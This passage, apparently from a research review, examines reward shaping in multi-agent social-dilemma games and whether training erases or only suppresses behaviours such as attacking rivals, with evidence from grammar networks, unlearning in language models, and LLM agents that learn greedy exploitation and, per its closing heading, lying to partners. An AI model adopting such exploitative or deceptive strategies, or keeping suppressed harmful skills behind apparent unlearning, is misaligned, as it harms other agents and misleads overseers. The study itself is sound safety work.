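$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{average reward of the others}}{\text{agent's own reward}}\right),$$

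and give each agent a target angle θ*. The agent's total reward is

$$U = r - k\,|\theta^{*} - \theta|,$$

where r is its own payoff and k sets the strength of the shaping. The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if the others get everything. An agent with 3 apples whose companions average 1 is at about 18°. If its target is 45°, it loses reward for a gap of 27°.

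This reward depends on how points are divided, not on how many there are, so an agent with a 45° target scores the same on the second term whether everyone is equally rich or equally poor. Under the formula as written, an agent with a 0° target loses a little whenever the others earn anything, so it isn't quite selfish and has a slight reason to hold them back.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play. The table gives the average total reward per group at the end of training. HarvestPatch is a version of Harvest with separate apple patches.

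| Target angle of every agent | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (selfish) | 588 | −10 |
| 45° (prosocial) | 666 | 1 |
| 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 564 |

The selfish populations began with negative returns because the agents fired at one another so often. The agents quickly learned to avoid this but never began to cooperate.

That early firing probably came from random action choices rather than skill. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) saw the same thing in two-agent Cleanup and attributed it to the networks' random starting policies (*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*). An agent choosing at random among eight actions fires about 125 times in 1,000 steps. Every kind of agent they trained, shaped or selfish, started this way and soon stopped.

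This makes the fining beam a poor test of whether prosocial shaping has a lasting effect, because agents trained without the shaping also stop firing, possibly before they learn to aim.

Exploitation continued after the agents stopped firing. In all ten of Wei and colleagues' runs with selfish pairs, one agent cleaned while the other took almost all the apples. When the reward combined altruism and fairness, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs on the harder version of the game. Wei and colleagues note as a limitation that these agents tend not to punish free riders.

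### Envy keeps the beam in use

Hughes and colleagues used an intrinsic reward that can have the opposite effect on the beam. They adapted it from a model in behavioral economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes. Agent i receives

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j,\,0),$$

where r<sub>i</sub> is the agent's own payoff at that step and N is the number of agents. Because agents seldom collect apples at the same moment, the formula compares running totals e, in which older rewards gradually fade:

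$$e_j^{t} = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^{t}.$$

The discount factor γ and the setting λ together control the fading. The α term lowers the agent's reward when others are ahead of it, which Hughes and colleagues loosely call envy. The β term, which they call guilt, lowers its reward when it is ahead of others. Their strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Guilt counts as prosocial shaping for an agent that is ahead, since harming a rival widens the gap and lowers the agent's reward. Envy alone does not, because it lowers an agent's reward when others do well. A designer might still add envy for its effect on the group.

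Suppose one of five agents has an envy term with α = 5 and no guilt term. One rival is 4 points ahead of it and the other three are well behind, so its envy penalty is 5/4 × 4 = 5 points per step. If the agent hits the rival, the agent loses 1 point and the rival's running total drops by 50. This removes the 5-point penalty from that step until the rival is ahead again. A selfish agent would lose 1 point for the same hit and gain nothing.

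In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. It fined agents that overharvested, which made restraint the better policy for them. The fines removed a very large amount of reward. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy penalty so that it no longer coincided with overharvesting, effective policing did not develop.

Envy did not help in Cleanup, where a fine can discourage an agent from taking apples but does not directly make cleaning more attractive. Guilt worked better, and in groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned the river. However, guilty agents were easy to exploit, and nearly the whole group had to have the guilt term for this to work.

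A designer who checked only whether the apples lasted could approve a group containing an agent with constant practice at hitting moving targets. Agents tend to stop using the fining beam under both selfish and altruistic training, but envy gives an agent a reason to keep firing it. The agent could use the same skill for attacks with another purpose, though this is an inference, because Hughes and colleagues did not retrain the punishing agents on a different reward.

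Envious agents also harm agents that haven't misbehaved. In a small game called Take apples, Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed all the apples the richer one had not yet collected. Selfish agents had no reason to press it and didn't, but envious agents did, although they gained no apples and the richer agent had done nothing except start with more. They lost no points by pressing the button, so this falls just short of spite as defined here, but it is much closer to harm for its own sake than anything in Gathering.

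How the intrinsic reward is chosen also affects whether agents keep using the beam. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), a small network computed each agent's intrinsic reward from all five agents' rewards, and an evolutionary process, rather than a designer, selected the network's weights. In one version, each agent had its own reward network, selected for that agent's own score. In another, all five shared a reward network, selected for the group's total score. In Harvest, agents with individual reward networks used the beam more than agents that shared a network based on recent rewards. This makes sense because a hit lowers the group's score by 51 points but the shooter's by only 1. Agents that shared a network based on expected future rewards also fired more, so sharing a network was not enough by itself to keep firing low.

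### What the agent observes

Setting α and β to zero would not change the behavior of an envious agent with frozen weights. Hughes and colleagues' agents observe every player's running total at each step. Those totals come from the game's own payoffs, which α and β don't affect, so the agent would still see that a rival is ahead and fire.

The experimenter could also hide the running totals. If the agent then fired less, it would most likely be because it could no longer tell who was ahead. It would still have the skill, and might well resume firing as soon as the totals came back.

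The agents in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* receive their own last intrinsic reward as an input, so setting it to zero could change the behavior of even a frozen agent. An experimenter could separate this effect from the reward's effect on training by still computing the reward and feeding it to the network, but no longer using it for training.

### Moving selfish agents to cooperation

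Most of these studies apply shaping from the first step of training. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, instead started with agents that had already learned to be selfish. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

$$R_i' = s\,R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward, so the reward is selfish when s = 1. With seven agents and s = 1/7, every agent's points count equally. The "self-interest level" is the largest s at which cooperation is still the better choice for every agent.

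Willis and colleagues used two seven-player games, Commons Harvest and Clean Up, which pose the same dilemmas as Harvest and Cleanup. They first trained agents with s = 1, starting with one player and adding the others one at a time. They then lowered s in nine stages and trained for 18 million steps in each. The table gives the total reward at the end of several stages, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations in parentheses.

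| Share kept, s | Weight on each other agent, relative to own | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 1/5 | 208 (231) | – |
| 0.33 | 1/3 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 2/5 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 1/2 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 3/5 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |

In Commons Harvest, all five runs had recovered by s = 0.29. The wide spread at s = 0.46 and s = 0.33 suggests that only some runs had recovered at those values. Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up.

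They chose selfish starting policies deliberately. If even these move to cooperation at a given s, then cooperation is probably the only stable outcome there. Above the threshold, cooperation may still be possible, but a selfish equilibrium may exist beside it. Another of their experiments supports this. They took agents that had only ever played alone, put them in a group and trained them with s slightly above the estimated range. These agents also reached cooperation, though more slowly than at the threshold. A group's history therefore seems to matter in this region, with selfish habits persisting at a level of sharing that would have been enough for agents without them. (The comparison is loose, because the two sets of agents also went through different training schedules.)

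The threshold suggests that if a designer raised s only slightly after the agents had learned to cooperate, to just above 0.33, their behavior might not change, because cooperation can still be an equilibrium there. A return to s = 1 should bring overharvesting back. Willis and colleagues tested the incentive to defect by mixing trained cooperators and defectors in Commons Harvest. With selfish reward, an agent did better with the defecting policy however many of the others cooperated. The payoffs then favor defection as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation collapsed when the incentive to cooperate stopped.

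Willis and colleagues only lowered s and never raised it again, so this prediction is untested. Their first phase of training comes closest to a test. In all five runs of Commons Harvest, groups of two to four selfish players kept the apples growing. When the groups grew to between five and seven players, the same agents began to overharvest and the total reward collapsed. Each agent bears a smaller share of the harm from overharvesting in a larger group, so it had less incentive for restraint. The agents lost the restraint they had learned, although they had learned it from the game's own payoffs and not from shaping.

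Clean Up would be a useful test of whether an agent keeps a skill it has stopped using. In one recorded run, an agent became a full-time cleaner after reward sharing began. It picked no apples, and its only reward was its share of what the others picked. If s returned to 1, it would receive nothing, so it would have an incentive to harvest again. It knew how to harvest before the sharing began, so the time it took to resume would indicate how much of that skill was left. Overharvesting is a less useful test, because taking the last apple in a patch requires no skill beyond picking apples.

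In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose among mushrooms that benefit different players. Eating green ones, which benefit everyone, is the best strategy even for a selfish agent, because whichever kind the agents eat grows back in greater numbers. Selfish agents found this strategy if they started in small groups, where a green mushroom gives each player more, but those that started in a group of five settled on red mushrooms, which reward only the eater. As in Stag Hunt, shaped agents that kept eating green mushrooms after the shaping ended might only have been serving their own interest.

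### Taking the reward away

No published study seems to have trained gridworld agents with a prosocial intrinsic reward, removed it, continued training them on selfish reward and reported how often they attacked one another. It is therefore unknown whether attacks would return in these games, or how fast.

The closest experiment changes the agents' situation without updating their weights. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained agents that shared rewards with one another in proportions that changed at random every episode. Each agent received a noisy reading of who was sharing with whom and a measure of how unreliable that reading was. For the test, Baker switched off all sharing and gave the agents accurate readings, so they played the original selfish game and could observe that no rewards were shared.

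In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained only on selfish reward always defected. Baker's agents mostly cooperated with each other, but they defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. They thus cooperated and punished defectors without any prosocial reward. Agents that shared rewards equally during training, and knew this for certain, never learned to treat the two kinds of partner differently.

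Baker also tested physical attacks in Oasis, a simulated world with three agents and one source of food. Every agent loses 1 unit of health per step, and the food restores between 2.1 and 2.7 units per step in total, which is enough for two agents but not three. An attack takes 5 units from a nearby target. An agent earns 1 point for each step it survives. When it dies, it loses 100 points and sits out for 100 steps.

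Selfishly trained agents died often, and the deaths were spread about equally among all three. Baker's agents died less often, but in some groups one agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. The other two had formed an alliance and were keeping it away from the food. Training that included prosocial rewards had produced agents that could attack together. This is exploitation, since the attacks secured food for the attackers.

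Baker's agents never stopped using their attacking skill, so these results don't show that such a skill survives disuse. Baker randomly split the agents into groups that shared rewards, and one possible split left every agent on its own. Under this rule, rewards were purely selfish in half of all training episodes with two agents and a third of those with three, although the agents often could not be sure of it. Baker also trained agents in Harvest and Cleanup. They reached a high total reward in the selfish test, but Baker reported no figures on beam use.

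The expected result of the missing experiment depends on whether attacking with the beam increases an agent's own reward. It does in Gathering when apples are scarce, so attacks should return there under selfish reward, and relearning times would show whether earlier practice at attacking had sped up their return.

The prediction for an envious agent with the fining beam is the reverse. Without the envy term, it loses a point each time it hits another agent, so further training on selfish reward should make it fire less. The other agents might then start to overharvest again, because the fines had restrained them. Agents whose rewards the designer had never changed would be causing harm again, and an experimenter who tracked only the formerly envious agent would miss it.

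## Whether training erases an unused behavior or only suppresses it

The most detailed evidence on whether a network keeps a skill it has stopped using comes from Luo and colleagues, who taught a network a set of grammar rules, then kept training it on text that left out half of them. They measured separately whether the network still used the missing rules and whether its internal activity still reflected their meaning.

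### A grammar with half its rules removed

The grammar builds a sentence from the top down. It starts with one symbol, replaces it with a pair of symbols, replaces each of those with a pair, and so on. Every symbol has several alternative pairs, which work like synonyms. A toy version with two levels could have these rules:

| Symbol | Ways to write it |
|---|---|
| S | A B, or B A |
| A | x y, or z x |
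| B | y y, or z z |

If S becomes A B, the sentence could be "x y z z" or "z x z z", and both mean the same thing. No pair belongs to two symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from "z x" to A. If we then delete the rule that turns A into "z x", A still appears constantly in the training text, but always as "x y".

The main experiment used four levels, 24 symbols per level and six pairs per symbol, which makes sentences of 16 tokens. Luo and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, for a million steps to predict the next token. They then kept only three of the six pairs for every symbol, which cut the number of possible sentences from about 11 trillion to 344 million, and continued training for up to 10 million steps. The deleted rules never appeared in this second phase, but the training did not explicitly penalize them.

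They measured behavior by having the network write sentences, identifying the rule behind each pair, and counting the share that were deleted rules. This share starts at one half. To measure what remained inside the network, they took a sentence made of kept rules and swapped one pair for a deleted synonym, such as "z x" for "x y" in the toy version. They then compared the network's internal activity near the end of the two sentences. A similarity close to 1 means the network represents the two pairs as equivalent. As a baseline, they also swapped in a different symbol altogether. If the similarity drops to that baseline, the network no longer connects the deleted pair with its old meaning.

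### Fast suppression and slow erasure

The network soon stopped using the deleted rules. Their share fell from one half to almost zero at every level, first for the bottom rules, which produce the tokens, and last for those at the top. Meanwhile, the internal similarity stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training.

The network could also still use deleted rules when they appeared in a text. Luo and colleagues gave it sentences that used deleted rules early on but ended in a token that followed from kept rules. Its predictions of that token stayed close to the best possible long after it had stopped using deleted rules in its own writing, and got worse only when the internal similarity fell.

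Suppression took longer for higher rules. With three pairs kept per symbol, the time grew by a factor of about √3 per level, so the top rules took about five times as long to disappear as the bottom ones. The higher a rule is, the weaker its statistical link to any single token, and a weaker link gives a weaker training signal. (This explanation comes from a simplified model that matches the real network only at the bottom level, so why the pattern holds higher up is still an open question.)

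The two declines have different causes, as the effect of the learning rate shows. The training method, Adam, makes every step roughly the same size η, however strong the signal is. If the steps keep pointing the same way, the weights move a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the steps point in random directions, most of the movement cancels out and the distance is only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore

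$$t \approx \frac{d}{\eta}\ \text{(steady push)}, \qquad t \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^{2}\ \text{(random drift)}.$$

Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates that spanned a factor of ten. The time to suppression followed the first formula, and the time to erasure followed the second. With a learning rate ten times lower, suppression takes ten times as long and erasure takes a hundred times as long. A lower learning rate therefore lengthens the period when the behavior has disappeared but what supports it remains.

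If random drift causes erasure, pushing harder against the behavior should not speed up the erasure. To test this, the researchers changed the training to stop pushing a wrong token down once the network gave it less than about 1/3,000 of the top token's probability. The share of deleted rules then settled at a low value instead of continuing to shrink, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before.

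Two additions to training changed the slow decline without changing the fast one. The first was weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. It sped up erasure when it was strong enough to outpace the drift. Weight decay acts over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength, so η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1 give 100,000 steps. The second addition pulled the weights back toward their values before fine-tuning. A weak pull delayed erasure and a strong one prevented it for the whole run, but the network still stopped using the deleted rules. Adding such a pull to preserve an agent's other abilities may therefore preserve the unwanted one too.

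### How fast the deleted rules came back

To test whether the surviving representations made any practical difference, Luo and colleagues took copies of the network from different points in the fine-tuning and retrained them on the full grammar. They counted a level as relearned when its share of deleted rules first reached 0.45, just short of the original 0.5. They also trained the same kind of network from random weights. The table compares relearning speed with that of the fresh network, in a single run.

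| Level of the rule | Relearning after suppression, before erasure | Relearning after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (top) | Faster, by the largest factor | Still faster |
| 3 | Faster | Slower |
| 2 | Faster | Slower |
| 1 (bottom) | Slower | Slower |

The bottom level is an exception because its rules are so easy that a fresh network learns them in very few steps, while the fine-tuned network first has to undo the suppression. Above level 2, each further level takes a fresh network roughly six times as much training as the one below it, so a network that still has the representations saves the most training at the highest levels.

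Relearning time is thus informative mainly for behaviors that are hard to learn initially. Defecting in a matrix game takes no skill, so it resembles a bottom-level rule in this respect, while hunting down a moving rival is probably more like a higher-level rule.

Relearning also began to slow while a linear probe could still identify the symbols behind deleted rules almost perfectly. Fine-tuning kept making those rules less probable, so retraining had more suppression to reverse. A longer relearning time is therefore not enough to show erasure.

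As with the apple gatherers, some of the network's head start over a fresh one may come from knowing the rules that were kept. A fairer control would be a network that had learned only the restricted grammar.

### English without French, and other networks

Luo and colleagues included a control of that kind when they repeated the experiment with real languages. They trained a transformer with 34 million parameters on passages in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, then on English alone. Well before step 100 of the English-only training, the network had almost stopped writing French. To see what remained, they compared its internal activity for normal French sentences and for the same sentences in shuffled order. If the two are similar, the network has lost much of its ability to represent what a French sentence means. The similarity rose sharply only after about 100 steps.

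They then resumed bilingual training from several points. After 100 steps of English-only training, French returned to its old level almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, relearning French took nearly as long as learning it did in a network that had only ever learned English. It was still faster than starting from random weights, but most of that head start came from knowing English.

French stayed suppressed but easily recoverable for a much shorter time than the deleted grammar rules did. Weight decay does not explain the difference. At the settings used, it would need about 167,000 steps to take effect, which is longer than the whole run, and networks trained without it followed the same pattern. Results for English and Turkish were similar. In two larger code-writing models fine-tuned to use a single formatting style, the gap between suppression and erasure appeared only in some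 cases.

A still larger model can stop using a skill unaided, and begin to lose it, within 20 training steps. Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Remain But Access Fails*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on one family of tool-using tasks and then on another. Success on the first family fell from around 80% to zero within 6 to 10 steps of training on the second. When unaided success first reached zero, the model still solved 77% to 84% of requests if the prompt named the procedure each one called for. The name reveals part of the answer, but the original model solved none of the requests even with it. After 20 steps, success with the name had fallen to between 57% and 59% under two training methods and to zero under a third.

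Other traces last much longer. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition networks on one language and then switched them to another. Within 4,000 updates, the networks' accuracy on the first language was about the same as on shuffled input. They still relearned it in 14.3% fewer steps than networks that had never been trained on it, and in 12.8% fewer than networks that had started with a different language. The trace was in the lowest layers, which process raw sound, and it leveled off instead of fading. Replacing those layers with layers from a network without the early exposure removed much of the advantage.

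This saving is close to the 18% that Zhou measured for invented facts. In that work, the benefit of earlier learning stayed about the same between 50 and 250 steps of unrelated training, while performance dropped and then partly recovered without any practice. Apparent forgetting is therefore a poor guide to how much time a network will save in relearning.

If a former attacker has a trace like the one in the speech networks, it may consist mostly of basic perception, such as the ability to tell a rival from an apple. An agent that had always avoided rivals would also have this ability.

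### Results that look like erasure or recovery

Prompting for a suppressed behavior is the easiest way to look for it, but can miss behavior that retraining would bring back. Luo and colleagues gave the fine-tuned network the first half of a sentence, often containing deleted rules, and let it write the rest. It used almost entirely kept rules, even while it could still quickly relearn the deleted ones at the higher levels. Prompting worked for Qiu and colleagues, perhaps because their later training was on different tasks, whereas Luo's network had learned to avoid the deleted rules in the same kind of sentence where it used to write them.

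Much later in the fine-tuning, deleted rules at the top level became more common again in these continuations, but this was a sign of erasure, not of the behavior returning. The network could no longer identify what a first half written with deleted rules stood for, so it often wrote a second half that didn't fit, and some mismatches happened to form a deleted rule. Similarly, an agent that had lost the ability to aim might still occasionally hit a rival by accident.

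Experiments on a simpler network show how hard it is to establish that training has erased something. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) used a network that compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs the features. They trained it to silence its output for one feature, B, and tested how well various methods could still distinguish inputs with B from inputs without it. Their measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The encoder, which produces the four numbers, stayed fixed during this training in one version and kept learning in the other.

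| Method of detecting B | Encoder fixed | Encoder kept learning |
|---|---|---|
| Output, after restoring one old setting | 0.820 | 0.501 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| Probe built from decision trees | 0.931 | 0.722 |
| The same tree probe, with noise added | 0.915 | 0.502 |

With the encoder fixed, the silenced output scored 0.504. Restoring its bias, a single number that shifts the output up or down, brought back most of the detection. When the encoder kept learning, both this repair and the linear probe failed, so B seemed to be gone. The tree probe still detected it, but a little noise hid what was left.

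B had faded mainly because the network was learning to reconstruct the other 15 features. B's signal interfered with those outputs, so training weakened it, even when B's own output played no part in the training. When Samanta and colleagues removed B from the inputs during this stage, the encoder's weights for B did not change. The slow loss in the grammar network, by contrast, came from random drift.

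They also found a repair that only seemed to work. It made the silenced output respond again, but the output responded more strongly to inputs without B, so its detection score was 0.159, far worse than guessing. It would be a similar mistake to count a rise in a former attacker's shots as a recovered skill without checking whether the agent fires mainly when a rival is in the way.

Retraining can also mislead, because it may teach the behavior again. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), Xu, Yue and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to language models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. One method lowered accuracy on the targeted text from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings, and one round of retraining on the same text raised it to about 77%. Some of that gain could be new learning. Retraining on unrelated text also restored performance, though more slowly.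 This is better evidence of suppression, because unrelated text can't teach the missing material. If attacks returned after further training in a world without rivals, that would be similarly strong evidence.

In the same experiments, some unlearning runs ruined the models' performance on everything, and retraining could not repair it. Permanently erasing the target while leaving everything else intact was very hard, and Xu and colleagues identified only one apparent case.

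### From grammar to attacks

None of these experiments involves harm. Using a deleted grammar rule also brings no reward and involves no opponent, so the rule's return is neither exploitation nor spite. The experiments test whether a skill survives disuse, and they can't show whether an agent would choose to use it. They do show that a behavior can disappear long before the network loses what supports it. A lower rate of selfish choices is therefore weak evidence that a language-model agent has "unlearned" a selfish strategy, and misbehavior that returns when large models are trained further may not be newly learned.

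The length of the delay could differ under reward. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that reinforcement learning preserved a model's earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning did, at similar performance on the new task. They attribute this to its smaller change to the model's output probabilities. A suppressed attack might therefore last longer in an agent trained on reward. But Qiu and colleagues found no such protection when they tested GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Success with the procedure's name fell from about 85% to 58% under GRPO and from 77% to 59% under supervised training.

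The grammar network never encountered a deleted rule during fine-tuning, but an apple gatherer that has stopped firing still encounters other agents all the time and may need to dodge them. The parts of its attacking skill that also help with dodging, such as tracking where a rival is heading, will probably last. Parts with no other use, such as timing a second shot, might fade, and more quickly if they interfere with what the agent does now.

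The biggest difference is where the examples for relearning come from. When Luo and colleagues retrained their network, deleted rules made up half of the rules in the new text, so the network saw plenty of examples regardless of what it wrote. An agent trained on reward gets examples only from its own attacks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018) describes agents that had learned to find a reward in one corner of their world. When the reward moved to the opposite corner, they all took a long time to find it because their policies steered them away from it. An ordinary agent was just as slow after later moves, but agents that also kept slower-changing records of each action's value soon relearned much faster.

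A penalty for attacking could steer an agent away in the same manner. An experimenter could supply the missing examples by training the agent to imitate recorded attacks, and compare its progress with that of an agent that had never attacked. Putting a separate copy of the agent back on selfish reward would show whether it starts attacking without being shown how.

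## Language-model agents trained on selfish and then moral reward, and the reverse

A full test of whether selfish behavior survives prosocial training would have three phases: selfish reward, prosocial reward, then selfish reward again. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) ran the first two phases on Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google language model with about 2 billion parameters that had already been trained to follow instructions. The model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, answering each round with one of two words, one meaning cooperate and the other defect.

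The opponent was either another learning model or Tit-for-Tat, a fixed rule that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Training ran for 1,000 episodes, and Tennant and colleagues repeated it with five random seeds.

### A utilitarian reward and a deontological one

The selfish reward was the model's own payoff from the game. Tennant and colleagues compared it with two moral rewards. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs, so the other player's payoff had a weight w of 1. The deontological reward did not depend on the payoffs. It was −3 if the model defected against an opponent that had just cooperated, and 0 otherwise.

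With Baumann and colleagues' payoffs, the utilitarian reward gives 2 points more for cooperating than for defecting, whatever the opponent does. The deontological reward doesn't penalize defecting against a defector, so two players who defect forever both get the maximum score of zero. A low rate of cooperation is therefore a failure by the utilitarian standard but not necessarily by the deontological one, for which the better measure is how often the model defects against a cooperator.

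Both of these rewards replace the game's payoff instead of adding to it. Suppose a designer added the 3-point penalty to Baumann and colleagues' payoffs. After the opponent had cooperated, defecting would bring 1 instead of 4 if the opponent cooperated again, and −2 instead of 1 if it defected, so cooperating would be better in both cases. After the opponent had defected, there would be no penalty, so defecting would still be better. An agent that considered one round at a time would then play exactly like Tit-for-Tat, and it would go back to always defecting if the penalty were removed.

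### The switch at episode 500

In the runs relevant to persistence, the model trained on the selfish reward for 500 episodes, then on a moral reward for another 500. It learned to defect in the selfish phase. It moved away from that strategy in the moral phase, but during training its behavior did not fully match that of models given a moral reward from the start.

Some of the shortfall may be due to less moral training rather than a habit left over from the selfish phase. The switched models had 500 episodes of moral reward, and the purely moral models had 1,000. A fairer comparison is with a purely moral model at its own episode 500.

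The deontological reward has another problem that would slow recovery against Tit-for-Tat in particular. A model that always defects soon faces an opponent that always defects. The reward does not penalize defecting against a defector, so the model has nothing to learn from. The penalty also becomes rarer as selfish training brings the model closer to constant defection. Tit-for-Tat's last move is the model's own move from two rounds ago, so the penalty applies only if the model cooperated then and defects now. If the model cooperates at random with probability p, this happens in a share p(1 − p) of rounds, which is a quarter when the model cooperates half the time and about one in a hundred when it cooperates 1% of the time.

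The utilitarian reward does not have this gap, since cooperating raises the total payoff even against a defector. But the model must sometimes try cooperating to learn from this reward, so the lack of practice that slowed Baumann and colleagues' simple learners could slow this model too.

After training, Tennant and colleagues tested the models without further learning. The models that had switched from selfish to moral reward behaved much like those trained on moral reward throughout. Training and test figures can differ for ordinary reasons. For example, a model that has been defecting against Tit-for-Tat encounters few cooperative moves during training, so its training figures include few responses to cooperation.

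The moral behavior remained in tests that gave no moral reward, but this is weak evidence of persistence because the policy was frozen. Tennant and colleagues did not test whether the behavior would last through another 500 episodes of selfish reward.

### "Unlearning" without removal

Tennant and colleagues describe the second phase as unlearning a selfish strategy. They use "unlearning" to mean that the model changes which principles it prioritizes, and not that the training is meant to remove knowledge.

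In the terms used here, that is a claim about disposition, meaning that the model used to defect in a certain situation and now tends not to. The claim doesn't require the model to have lost the ability to work out which choice exploits a cooperator, and it would be surprising if 500 episodes had destroyed that ability. Luo and colleagues' grammar network, after all, stopped using its deleted rules long before it lost what supported them. The experiment did not set out to achieve "unlearning" in the stronger sense common in research on deleting data from models.

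The model also has very little skill to lose, as in the other matrix games. The selfish phase probably strengthened a choice already available to it instead of teaching it a new ability.

### Did the model learn a rule or a word?

Tennant and colleagues also tested the models with the meanings of the two action words swapped, so that the word for cooperating meant defecting and vice versa. The swap changed the models' behavior.

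A model that had learned to give weight to the opponent's payoff, or to follow the rule against betraying a cooperator, should follow the new description and pick the other word. A model that had only learned to favor a particular word would keep producing it and would now be defecting. For example, using invented numbers, if a model cooperates 90% of the time with the words it trained on, it would still cooperate 90% of the time after the swap if it follows meanings, but only 10% if it follows words. A rate in between suggests a mixture.

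The change in behavior therefore means that at least part of the apparent moral disposition was a preference for a word. If moral reward taught the model partly to say one word, selfish reward may have taught it partly to say the other, and "unlearning selfishness" then partly meant replacing one verbal habit with its opposite. Such a habit should be easy to install and reverse, so its return would be little evidence of a persistent tendency to exploit.

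It also weakens any conclusion about skill. To exploit its opponent under new labels, the model must connect each word with its consequences for both players. A small model that fails to do this after the swap may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but follow a strong habit, and the swap can't distinguish between the two. Asking the model directly which word would leave the opponent worse off might help, since it tests the knowledge without requiring the model to act on it.

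Tennant and colleagues found that certain moral strategies learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma generalized to other matrix games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are so similar, and the training so long, that this hardly proves generalization. The swap strengthens this objection, because if two games use the same format and the same pair of words, a preference for one of the words will look like a moral principle in both.

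Selfish training also changed the models' answers outside the games, on prompts unrelated to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Such prompts would be worth giving to a model after its moral phase, because moral reward depends only on how the model plays the training game and may not reverse all of these changes.

### Cooperative models trained on their own payoff

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) approximated the reverse order by taking models that tended to cooperate and rewarding each only for its own payoff. The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Their cooperative tendencies came from general training rather than from a moral reward in the same games, so the experiment only loosely mirrors the first one.

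Each model played against itself, with one set of weights in both roles, for ten rounds per game. There were three games:

- A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the name removed and the actions relabeled A and B so that the models could not simply recall what they had read about it.
- Split No-Comm, in which two players divide hats, books and balls. An item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, both players can see all the values, and each states how much of every item it wants.
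- Trust-and-Split, in which the players divide ten coins. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange one message apiece and then state how many coins they want.

In Trust-and-Split, if the two players ask for more than ten coins in total, they split the coins in proportion to what they asked for. Over many rounds, both players do best by being honest about their hands and letting the winner take all ten coins each time. A greedy player asks for ten coins whatever it holds. When it has the losing hand and its partner is cooperative, it ends up with five coins, which are worth 5 points to it but would have been worth 50 to its partner.

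The right-hand column below shows averages over winning and losing hands. Piche and colleagues set the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Trust-and-Split (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 50 |
| Defect against a cooperator | 5 | 52.5 |
| Cooperate against a defector | 0 | 25 |
| Both defect | 1 | 27.5 |

Trust-and-Split is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a very small temptation. Greed raises a player's payoff by an average of 2.5 points per round and lowers the partner's by 25, so an agent that gave its partner's payoff a weight of just over 0.1 would do better to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, with the payoffs used here, the weight would have to exceed 2/3 to make cooperation the better choice against a cooperator.

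Individual reward led to greedy play in all three games and every model family. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model started with average rewards above the greedy level and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play and then collapsed to it, while the Llama and Gemma models started out playing badly and moved directly to greedy play.

For the Llama and Gemma models in the splitting games, then, there was no cooperation to lose. Selfish training taught them to play, and what they learned was to ask for everything. Only the declines count as evidence that reward for individual payoff can override a cooperative tendency. (That tendency is not a fixed quantity either. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, found that fine-tuned models cooperated less, on average over six games, when they could see forty past rounds instead of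 two.)

The greedy strategies were simple. In Split No-Comm, the agents asked for the maximum of every item, including items their partner valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then each demanded all the coins. Agents can easily learn by trial and error to give the same answer every time, while cooperation requires a different answer for each hand. This may be part of why even a small temptation was enough to make them greedy.

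All of this is exploitation rather than spite, because the greedy player's five low-value coins are still worth something to it, even if the other player loses far more than it gains.

### Learning to lie to a partner that believes it

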